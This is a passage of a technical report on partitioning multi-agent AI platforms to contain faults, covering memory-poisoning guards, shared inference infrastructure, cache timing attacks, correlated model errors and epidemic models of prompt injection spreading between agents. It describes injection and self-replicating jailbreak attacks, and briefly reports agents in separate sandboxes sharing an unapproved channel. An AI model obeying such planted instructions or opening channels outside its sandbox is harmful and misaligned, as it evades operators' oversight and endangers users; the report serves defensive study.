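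Restoring a backup avoids tracing descendants, but it discards good records too. If an operator discovers the strike instruction after 30 days and restores a backup made before it was stored, the agents lose everything they learned in those 30 days. The backup may also bring back information that a customer has since asked the shop to delete, so the operator has to apply those deletions again.

Dividing the store makes tracing easier. If the returns agent has its own store and no route to a common one, the operator only has to search that store for descendants and check anything the agent sent to others in messages or files.

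### Filtering records instead of separating them

Agents that need the same records can't have fully separate stores, so researchers have also tried to keep bad records out or limit their influence. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks a record when an agent writes it, retrieves it or moves it from private to shared memory, and again before another agent reuses it.

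The guard calculates a risk score from eight signals, using fixed rules and no language model. Where the record came from and how it has spread carry the most weight. Other signals detect suspicious wording, such as claims to be already verified. A score of 0.34 keeps a record out of shared memory, a stricter limit than the 0.48 that blocks it from retrieval. Particular combinations of signals can also block a record with a lower score. The guard can reject a new record, quarantine it, or add a warning that nobody has verified it.

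Xiong and colleagues mostly tested groups of eight agents, three of which were attackers. One experiment compared the full guard with a version that used the same risk score but checked records only at retrieval. Groups completed 88.4% of tasks correctly with the full guard and 65.0% with the retrieval-only version. The share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent retrieved a poisoned record was 0.1% with the full guard and 21.6% with the retrieval-only version.

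In another test, removing the check on moving records into shared memory did more harm than removing any other check. Without it, the success rate fell from 73.6% to 60.0% and the share of damaged answers rose from 0.9% to 14.5%. This supports putting the strictest control where a record becomes available to more agents, as the design with private stores and a checked path does.

Several conditions favoured the guard:

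- After each task, it learned from the benchmark's answer key whether the group had been right, and adjusted its trust in the records used. Without this feedback, the success rate in the main comparison fell from 88.4% to 67.7%. A deployed system rarely has an answer key.
- It relied on accurate information about each record's origin. An attacker who can forge that information may get past it.
- The attackers generally did not know about the guard and so did not adapt to it.

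The benefit also shrank in larger groups. MAPLE-Guard reduced the share of damaged answers from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. In one attack through tools, groups using Google's Gemma model completed 33.3% of tasks with MAPLE-Guard but 60.5% with PIGuard, which only screens retrieved text for hidden instructions. MAPLE-Guard did little harm when there was no attack, changing success rates by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points.

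Filters have particular trouble with plain false statements. For example, "This carrier refunds lost parcels within 90 days" contains no suspicious instruction, and only someone who knows the carrier's terms can tell whether it is true. In work that Lin and colleagues cite, such statements got past content screening. Giving records from untrusted sources a lower rank restored some accuracy, but it could also exclude true information from those sources.

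Another approach limits the harm from bad records that get through. RobustRAG, also in Lin and colleagues' survey, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. If one of five passages is false, it can corrupt only one of the five answers. For a given question, the method can then certify a minimum quality for the final answer, as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a set limit. If a bad record has many descendants, the search might return enough of them together to exceed that limit.

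## Dividing access to AI models

Agents with separate tools and memories often still send their prompts to the same model endpoint. Each request passes through several layers behind that endpoint in order.

| Layer | What it does | Who shares it | How to divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account limits | Cap the requests or tokens an account may use | All agents on the account | A separate limit for each tenant |
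| Gateway | Checks credentials and forwards requests | All customers who use that address | Separate gateways for regions or customer groups |
| Queue | Holds requests until a server is free | Everyone waiting for the same model | Separate queues with their own servers |
| Router | Chooses the server | All customers of that model | A fixed group of servers for each customer group |
| Batch | Processes several requests together | Customers whose requests reach one server at the same time | Dedicated servers |
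| Cache | Keeps work already done on earlier text | One user, one organisation or everyone | A separate cache for each tenant |
| Model weights | Determine the answer | Everyone who uses the model | A different model |

Providers can divide the first six layers by running separate copies of them. This doesn't work for the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

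### Limits, gateways and queues

An account limit applies to all of a customer's agents together unless the operator divides it among its tenants. Enforcing it depends on the provider's software, which can fail. On June 2, 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI made an internal service open so many connections that it overloaded a shared backend. This disrupted the system behind the limits for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Codex then rejected requests as if users had exceeded their limits (OpenAI, 2026). A program normally responds to that error by waiting, and its operator may look for a runaway agent that doesn't exist.

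The same overload disrupted ChatGPT logins and delayed developers' requests, including those from customers who had paid for priority processing. A priority queue moves requests ahead of others waiting for the model, but these requests were delayed in a shared backend before the model began processing them.

A faulty network routing rule can stop nearly all requests. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025) reports that such a rule sent chat requests to the wrong backend on June 24, 2025, and most of them failed for 13 minutes. OpenAI said it would release network rules in stages from then on.

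### Routing that kept users on the wrong servers

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens. Users still got answers, but some were worse. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, according to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, a summary of the company's own account.

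The routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer the follow-up messages too. Suppose that 16% of requests go to bad servers and each user sends 20. If the router chose a server at random each time, 97% of users would get at least one bad answer, and the average user would get about three. With completely sticky routing, 16% of users would get 20 bad answers and the rest would get none. The total number of bad answers is the same, but the affected users can't get a good answer by trying again. For agents, sticky routing may spoil fewer tasks, since one bad answer can ruin a task.

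Customers who used Sonnet 4 through other companies' clouds were affected much less. The share of affected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. All three services offered the same model, so the difference came from how each one served it.

Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Anthropic closed the incident on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

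Something similar happened in Claude Code in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes each affected a different part of the traffic. This time the faults were in the product, so customers who called the models directly were not affected. Partial faults like these reach fewer people than an outage, but they can last for weeks.

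### Sharing a batch

A server that runs a large model spends much of its time moving the weights from memory to the processor. It can use each weight for many requests at once, so providers combine requests from different customers into a batch. At each step, the server produces one token for every request in the batch. Requests keep joining and leaving, so the batch size changes with the load.

The other customers' text does not enter the calculation, but the number of requests processed together can still change an answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch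 size affects how the processor splits up long sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this changing load as the main reason endpoints give different answers to the same prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its test, 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the batch no longer affected their order, all 1,000 outputs matched. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, now offers this method. It lets customers share a server without their requests changing each other's answers, but Morph puts the overhead at about 34%.

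An agent tested at a quiet time may therefore act differently under load. A crash is more serious, because a malformed request like those that crashed vLLM stops the work of everyone whose requests are in the batch.

### Sharing a cache

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token and uses them again when it processes later tokens. These results depend only on the text up to that point, so two prompts that start with the same words have the same results until they differ. Prompt caching stores the results and reuses them for the next prompt with the same beginning. "Refund parcel 17 today" and "Refund parcel 17 tomorrow" can share everything except the last word, while "Please refund parcel 17 today" starts differently and can reuse nothing from either. Caching particularly helps agents, because they usually resend the whole task so far with every call.

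If customers share a cache, one of them can use it to learn about another's prompts. The model starts answering sooner when the cache already holds the beginning of a prompt. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that the guess was right.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 providers shared cached prompts between customers. In these tests, run in September and October 2024, one user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another user then sent one with the same first 95%. The researchers compared the waiting times for 250 such prompts with those for 250 new ones. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure did so only for a model that produces embeddings. For the chat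 models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared cached text only within an organisation.

Gu and colleagues used their own random prompts, so they showed that an attacker could detect shared text, but did not show that anyone had stolen a real prompt. They warned the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, ran a similar test on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None of the three providers shared cached text between accounts when Fahey contacted them directly. But sharing reappeared when the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives its customers access to many providers:

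- Groq reported cached text for every request from the second customer.
- Fireworks started its answers measurably sooner.
- OpenAI reported cached text for 4.8% of requests. This is below the 50% that Fahey had set as the threshold for detection, but with random prompts even a few matches are hard to explain without sharing.

By default, OpenRouter uses its own account with each provider, so the provider treats all of OpenRouter's customers as a single customer. When customers supplied their own keys, they stopped sharing a cache. An agent platform that serves 100 tenants through one provider account has the same problem. It can open a separate account for each tenant, but each tenant then has to fill its own cache. Fahey would prefer providers to accept a tenant identifier with each request and keep a separate cache for each identifier.

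### Whether models, customers and regions fail separately

Some outages have stayed within one model. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) covers errors on January 10, 2026, that affected only the version of that model with a million-token context window. On March 4, an OpenAI scheduling system ran a backlog of infrastructure changes all at once, reducing capacity for about half an hour. OpenAI (2026) says some models had higher error rates than others.

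Examples of customer groups or regions failing separately are harder to find. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI reported errors for some ChatGPT users on the Free and Go plans, according to Pingoru's copy of the status entry, *Disruption in service availabilty for Free and Go users* (2026). On July 23, failed maintenance at an infrastructure supplier disrupted traffic to and from one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that some users had errors for almost seven hours. The supplier's automatic protection against attacks caused a second wave of errors after service had begun to recover.

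Other faults crossed every such boundary. On June 10, 2025, a daily system update cut many of OpenAI's model servers off from the network. OpenAI reports that error rates peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% for developers, so the separate products still shared servers. In July 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted the service that checks logins, and OpenAI (2026) lists errors in ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic's apps, developer interface and Claude Code also returned errors at the same time, and a second fault then stopped many users from signing in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026).

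Both patterns can occur within days of each other. On October 23, 2026, Anthropic had trouble with three of its models, and on October 24 it reported one incident for Opus 5.5 and a separate one for other models (Pingoru, *Elevated errors for other Claude models*, 2026). The next day, it investigated errors in five models at once, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.1 (Pingoru, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). On November 23, errors again affected at least five models (outages.live, *Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026).

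Running many servers or clusters does not stop a fault from spreading if one change reaches them all. In *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, Willison quotes OpenAI on an outage in December 2024. The company ran hundreds of clusters, but a new monitoring service overwhelmed the control planes of most of the large ones, and almost all its products failed for four hours.

OpenAI's *Elevated error rate for Responses API* (2026) notes that the company's public availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. Customers therefore can't use these figures to calculate how often a failure affects only one model or one group of customers.

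### Every copy has the same weights

Suppose the agent platform has ten cells, each with its own servers running the same model. An attacker sends customers in every cell an email with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. If the wording works on the model in one cell, it will probably work in the others, much as a poison request crashes every server that has the same bug.

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the instruction might succeed in one cell and fail in the next. But if it works 30% of the time, the chance that it works in at least one of ten cells is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Each cell still limits which tools and data a deceived agent can reach. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) identifies the general danger as a weakness that models share, even if it isn't severe in any single model.

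An operator can try to avoid shared weaknesses by running different models in different cells. Software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. If the programs fail independently, a majority vote among them will rarely be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All of them passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.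 In two cases, eight programs failed together. The students had worked separately but made some of the same mistakes in geometry and numerical calculation.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs by different agents made the same mistake, and many of the faulty programs had it: they drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

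Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all individual failures. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, according to the summary in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

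### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. An operator who picks the best model from each of two providers may therefore get models that share more errors than expected.

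Later studies found very different degrees of overlap. They measured it as a correlation, which is 1 if two models' errors rise and fall together exactly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

- In forecasting, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Human forecasters typically have 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. Leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. A leading model and an open-weight one had only 0.07.
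- On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

No single figure describes how independent two models are, so an operator has to test the intended pair on its own tasks.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how much of the overlap in failures comes from the models themselves. Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the affected questions look hard, and the adjustment hides the blind spot.

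The dispute matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to an operator. Knight and Leveson made the same point in 1986, arguing that someone running the programs cares only that they fail on the same input.

The chance that all models fail together is also higher than comparisons of pairs suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.1%), and adding newer models could lower this share but not raise it.

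### Switching to a second provider

Shared mistakes matter less in an outage, when any working model may be better than none. Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If 5% of each provider's downtime has a common cause, this rises to about 2.4 hours. A shared supplier can be such a cause. For example, the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic.

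The second provider also needs spare capacity for the extra work, as healthy zones do after a failover, and it may run out if all of the first provider's customers switch at once. A platform can avoid adding a sudden surge of its own by switching its tenants gradually, starting with urgent tasks. The platform also has to arrange a high enough account limit in advance, because a limit suited to occasional tests will be too low for its full traffic.

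A platform can sometimes get the same model from another cloud. This changes the agent's behaviour least and protects against a fault in one provider's routing, as the much lower figures for Bedrock and Vertex AI in 2025 suggest. It does not help with a weakness in the model's weights. A different model may help with that, but it may also interpret the same prompt differently or choose other tools.

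Changing models in the middle of a task is particularly risky. If the first model has requested a refund but not yet recorded the result, the second may request it again. To avoid this, a platform could pause unfinished tasks and use the second model only for new ones. It could also send the second model a small share of the work every day, so that it is tested on real tasks before an outage.

A platform that tries a second model whenever the first refuses a request gives an attacker another chance. If each model independently obeys a harmful instruction 10% of the time, trying them in turn raises the attacker's chance of success to 19%. Requiring both models to approve a payment lowers it to 1%. If the models tend to obey the same harmful instructions, both figures move towards 10%, so the second model makes less difference in either case.

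Automatic switching usually depends on errors or timeouts, so it can miss a fault like Anthropic's in 2025, when misrouted requests still produced answers. To notice such a fault, an operator has to send test questions and check the replies. Sticky routing makes this harder, because all the questions in one conversation may go to the same server. If 0.8% of conversations go to bad servers, an operator needs about 370 separate test conversations for a 95% chance of reaching a bad server, compared with 18 if 16% do.

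## Faults that spread from agent to agent across partitions

Agents with separate tools, memories and models may still send one another messages. On the agent platform, a returns agent in cell 3 might ask a shipping agent in cell 7 where a parcel is, and the answer crosses a partition.

Such messages can do something that ordinary requests can't. A poison request crashes a server, but reaches the next one only if somebody sends it again. An agent that receives a harmful message may act on it, rewrite it and send it to other agents, which may do the same. The fault then reproduces without any retries. Because each agent may change the wording, a filter that recognises the original can miss later versions. (Records in a shared memory store can also carry a fault onward.)

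*Prompt Infection* (2024) simulated how an instruction planted in one agent spread through towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The agents had no shared memory, so the instruction could spread only through conversation.

Ordinary mistakes can spread too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how small inaccuracies pass between cooperating agents over several rounds until the whole group agrees on something false. For example, the shipping agent might write that a parcel is "probably lost", and a second agent might shorten this to "lost". A third agent then issues a refund because the other two seem to agree, although the second relied on the first.

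### Epidemics with two levels of mixing

*Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba, 1997) models a disease that spreads mostly within households and occasionally between them. In a system of agents, a household corresponds to a cell, and an infected person to an agent that accepts a bad message and passes it on.

Their main result is

R* = μ × R_G

Here μ is the average number of agents affected when the fault enters a cell through one agent and spreads only inside that cell. R_G is the average number of agents in other cells that each affected agent affects. Their product, R*, is the average number of further cells to which one affected cell spreads the fault early in the outbreak.

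In a large population, the outbreak soon dies out if R* is 1 or less. If R* is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by chance, but it can also reach a substantial share of the population, as *Statistical inference for stochastic epidemic models with three levels of mixing* (2009) explains.

Suppose a fault affects 40 agents in each cell it enters, and each of them affects an average of 0.02 agents in other cells. Each affected cell then spreads the fault to R* = 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 more cells on average. The first cell leads to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The average total is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cells, or about 200 agents.

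If the operator doubles the size of the cells and the fault affects 80 agents in each, R* rises to 1.6, although no single agent has become more likely to pass the fault to another cell. According to the model, the fault now has a 64% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it reaches about 64% of all cells. To keep R* below 1, each agent would have to affect, on average, fewer than 0.0125 agents in other cells, half the limit for the smaller cells. The operator therefore has to limit cell size and cross-cell traffic together.

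μ depends on how cell sizes vary, not just on their average. A fault from outside is more likely to enter a large cell because more agents there can receive it. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) makes the same point about households. Suppose 90 cells have 20 agents each and ten cells have 220. The average is still 40, but 55% of agents are in the large cells. If the fault affects every agent in a cell it enters, μ is 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 220 = 130, and R* is 2.6.

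### Slowing the spread inside a cell

Doubling a cell's size doubles μ only if the fault spreads easily inside the cell. If each affected agent passes the fault to more than one other in its cell on average, an outbreak can reach a large share of the cell, regardless of size. If each passes it to only 0.6 others, the outbreak stops after an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, even in a very large cell.

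Ball and colleagues compare two ways of vaccinating a population divided into groups of 1,000 people. Each infected person infects about three others in the group and one elsewhere, which gives an R* of about 900. Vaccinating everyone in 80% of the groups lowers R* to 180, so the disease can still spread widely. Vaccinating 80% of the people in every group uses the same amount of vaccine but lowers R* to 0.5. However, R* rises above 1 again if coverage is only 50% in 1% of the groups.

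For agents, the equivalent of a vaccine might be a filter that stops an agent from accepting bad messages. The example suggests protecting most agents in every cell rather than all agents in most cells. A staged rollout that adds the filter one cell at a time would leave the platform in this example above the threshold until more than 99.8% of the cells have it.

The operator can also lower R_G, the spread to other cells. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits this kind of spread into five factors. The table uses invented values, chosen to give the 0.02 in the example.

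| Factor | Example | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages an affected agent sends to other cells | 1 an hour | Restricting who may write to whom |
| Time until someone stops the agent | 10 hours | Faster detection and withdrawal of its credentials |
| Share of messages that arrive | 80% | Quarantine for suspicious messages |
| Share of those that the receiving agent accepts | 5% | Strict message formats that carry data and no instructions |
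| Share of those that have a lasting effect | 5% | Starting each agent from a fixed, clean state |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves R_G. If the operator of the larger cells stops affected agents after five hours instead of ten, R* falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and probably lower, because the agents also have less time to spread the fault inside their own cell.

### Experiments that vary who talks to whom

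An early simulation shows how quickly a fault can spread without partitions. *Agent Smith* (2024) paired up to a million agents at random in each round of conversation. The attack used a manipulated image that made agents break their safety rules and pass the image on. It started with 1,024 carriers, and almost all the agents had succumbed before round 32. In a smaller test with 256 agents, ordinary hidden instructions infected no agents. Because the simulation dates from 2024, it is weak evidence of how easily current models would succumb.

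Later experiments varied how many neighbours each agent had. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave 36 made-up questions to six agents running on grok-4.3. One agent asserted a false answer, and the researchers counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. On average, 0.667 neighbours did so when each agent had two neighbours, 1.333 when each had four and 1.667 when each had five. This was a third of the neighbours each time, so the fault spread further only because more agents heard the false answer.

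The experiment's design largely determined that one-third figure. Each agent received a reliability rating for its own source and an 80% rating for the false report. Two of the six sources were rated below 80%, and the model followed the ratings in all 420 decisions. The result confirms the arithmetic of exposure but doesn't show how often agents accept false claims in normal work.

In 12 of the tasks, the runs continued until the false answer stopped spreading. It reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had either four or five. Adding links can therefore stop increasing the spread once every agent that would accept the claim has received it.

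Niu and colleagues also show that the number of links matters less if each agent can send only a fixed number of messages. An agent that divides ten messages among five neighbours instead of two sends fewer to each, and in their model the early rate of spread stays the same. Limiting how many messages an agent may send to other cells is therefore safer than limiting how many agents it may write to.

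Their computer simulations suggest leaving a margin below the threshold of 1, because in small populations the risk of an outbreak rises gradually instead of jumping at that point. In networks of 32 agents, they counted an outbreak when the fault reached at least seven. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when each affected agent passed the fault to an average of 0.64 others early on, and in 19.6% when the average was 1.2.

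Averages also hide differences in how many others each agent infects. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, agents infected by step 30 of a simulation had at least about 20 more steps in which to infect others. Even so, 43% of them infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the infections from this group. One likely reason for such differences is that some agents have more connections than others. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents running on Gemini-3.5-Flash form their own network. False content from central agents spread faster and further, while false content from agents at the edge often failed to spread. Correct information also spread better from central agents, so cutting them off would hinder its spread too.

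Even a few long-distance links can help a fault spread. *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents* (2025) tested four kinds of network with GPT-4o-mini, and rumours reached the largest share of agents in a "small-world" network, where most links join near neighbours and a few connect distant parts. Ball and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, a circle of people who have contact with their neighbours and occasionally with anyone else. If the infection has an 80% probability of passing between neighbours, the occasional contacts spread it nine times as effectively as they would without the local links.

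### When fewer links make a group easier to sway

A single message may convince an agent of a false claim, but an agent usually changes a shared habit, such as which name to use for something, only after encountering the alternative several times. Partitions affect the spread of false claims and shared habits differently.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied such habits with 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents. In each interaction, two agents chose between two words and succeeded if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. Once everyone used the same word, the researchers replaced some agents with "committed" ones that always used the other word. They measured how many committed agents it took to convert the rest at least half the time.

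The median depended heavily on the committed agents' positions. In the network with the most uneven connections, it was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

The next table compares groups where any agent can talk to any other with groups where each agent has only four fixed neighbours. It gives the median share of committed agents needed when they are placed at random. The preferred word is the one the fully connected group would normally settle on.

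| Model | Preferred word, all connected | Preferred word, four neighbours | Other word, all connected | Other word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

For most models, the groups with fewer links were easier to convert. One possible reason is that two committed agents make up half the contacts of an agent with four neighbours, but only a tiny share for an agent that talks to thousands. An operator who restricts contacts to stop false claims from spreading could therefore make it easier for a few persistent agents to change the group's habits.

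The simulations used response probabilities previously extracted from the four models, all several generations old, instead of querying the models live. Passaro and colleagues also did not divide their networks into cells. None of these experiments varied cell size and cross-cell traffic together, so the threshold R* = 1 has been calculated for agents but not measured.

### Partitions among living animals

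*Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of physical partitions using springtails, which are tiny soil animals. The animals could move between connected patches of habitat. In some networks the patches formed modules, with many links inside each module and few between them. The researchers wiped out the population of one patch and measured the effect on the others. In strongly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module where it began.

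In a mathematical model of the populations, modular networks supported fewer animals when there was no disturbance. With even a small local disturbance, the protection they gave made up for this.

The experiment supports the general idea of cells but doesn't test the epidemic threshold, because an empty patch harms its neighbours by sending them fewer animals, whereas a bad message produces more bad messages. Links can also help when the shock comes from outside. *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* reports that connections between patches protected experimental populations of the same species from dying out in a drought.

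### What the epidemic model leaves out

In the epidemic model, people who recover can't catch the disease again. A restarted agent may accept the same message an hour later, so a fault can circulate for longer than the model predicts. Niu and colleagues allow for this by letting agents lose a correction. R_G also changes during an outbreak as attackers and operators adapt. An attacker can raise it by rewording a message that no longer works, and an operator can lower it by blocking a channel, so a value measured on the first day may be wrong on the second.

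Links can also change. *MESA* (2026) points out that a declared communication plan shows only which messages are possible, while decisions made during the task determine which ones influence the result. Agents may also find channels that are missing from the plan. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes came to share an unapproved message channel in July 2026. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had connected some of its test environments to the internet, so operators have to check that a boundary works instead of assuming it does.

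A fault can also reach every cell without messages between them. If 40 agents in each of ten cells read and believe the same false web page, the fault affects 400 agents even though R_G is zero. Agents that use the same model are especially likely to react alike. An operator who sees the same error in all ten cells may suspect cross-cell messages and block them, which would not help.

Blocking them could even make matters worse if the agents in each cell develop the same bad habit on their own. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in six games over 20 rounds. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but some could see others' past choices. In one game, each agent decided how much to pay into a common pot. Contributions benefited the group, but each agent had an incentive to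 pay less.

The researchers arranged 40 of these one-way views in four patterns, one of which split the agents into two communities joined by a narrow bridge. That pattern was the worst in the three games where individual and group interests conflicted, and the group earned 13 to 33% less than with the best pattern. The choice of pattern made little difference in games where those interests agreed.

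Ilami and Heydari think each community settled into the harmful behaviour separately, and the bridge carried too little information to correct it. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the four patterns differed in several ways. It also doesn't show that more contact is always better, because in the game with the common pot the group did best when nobody could see anyone else's choices.

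### The boundary between agents

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published up to June 2026 and organises it around five boundaries, which separate an agent from its users, its tools, the actions it carries out, other agents, and outside content such as web pages. The review assigns each failure to the boundary that broke first. If a poisoned web page misleads one agent, which then misleads a second, the failure began at the boundary with outside content and spread across the boundary between agents.

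A message that crosses a boundary violates isolation only if it breaks that boundary's rules, which set how far to trust the message, what authority it has, which capabilities it may use and what data it may change. For example, the shipping agent may tell the returns agent where a parcel is, but should not be able to order a refund. The returns agent would treat such an order as a suggestion and check it.

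Researchers have tried several defences at the boundary between agents. Some systems assign a separate agent to inspect the others' work, some monitor the pattern of messages for unusual spread, and others trace a failure back to the agent and message that caused it. Jing and colleagues expect dividing memory, limiting privileges and monitoring the network to stay effective for longer than general filters for bad prompts, but they present this as a suggestion from the literature and have not tested it.

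Jing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks by users or through outside content have been studied more systematically than isolation between agents, failures that cross several boundaries, or recovery after a fault has reached stored data. Many tests examine one boundary at a time, and a defence that works at that boundary may fail once another agent has summarised the message. Jing and colleagues therefore call for tests that follow a fault from the first broken boundary to its final effects and check whether information about a message's origin survives each rewrite.

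## What isolation costs when agents are built to work together

A partition contains faults, but it also prevents the sharing of spare servers, cached results and useful lessons. Agents that cooperate lose the most, because their tasks need resources and information from other partitions.

### Spare servers

Suppose an agent platform has enough work to keep 100 servers busy on average. It needs more than 100, because work arrives unevenly and a server that stands idle now can't make up the lost time later. Queueing theory offers the square-root rule:

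s = a + β√a

Here a is the load (the average number of servers the work keeps busy), s is the number of servers to provide, and β is a margin the operator chooses. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain that the load fluctuates randomly by about √a, so a bigger system needs proportionally less spare capacity.

With β = 1, a load of 100 needs 100 + 10 = 110 servers. If the operator divides the platform into ten cells with a load of 10 each, every cell needs 10 + 3.2 servers, or 14 after rounding up. The ten cells together need 140 servers, 27% more for the same load.

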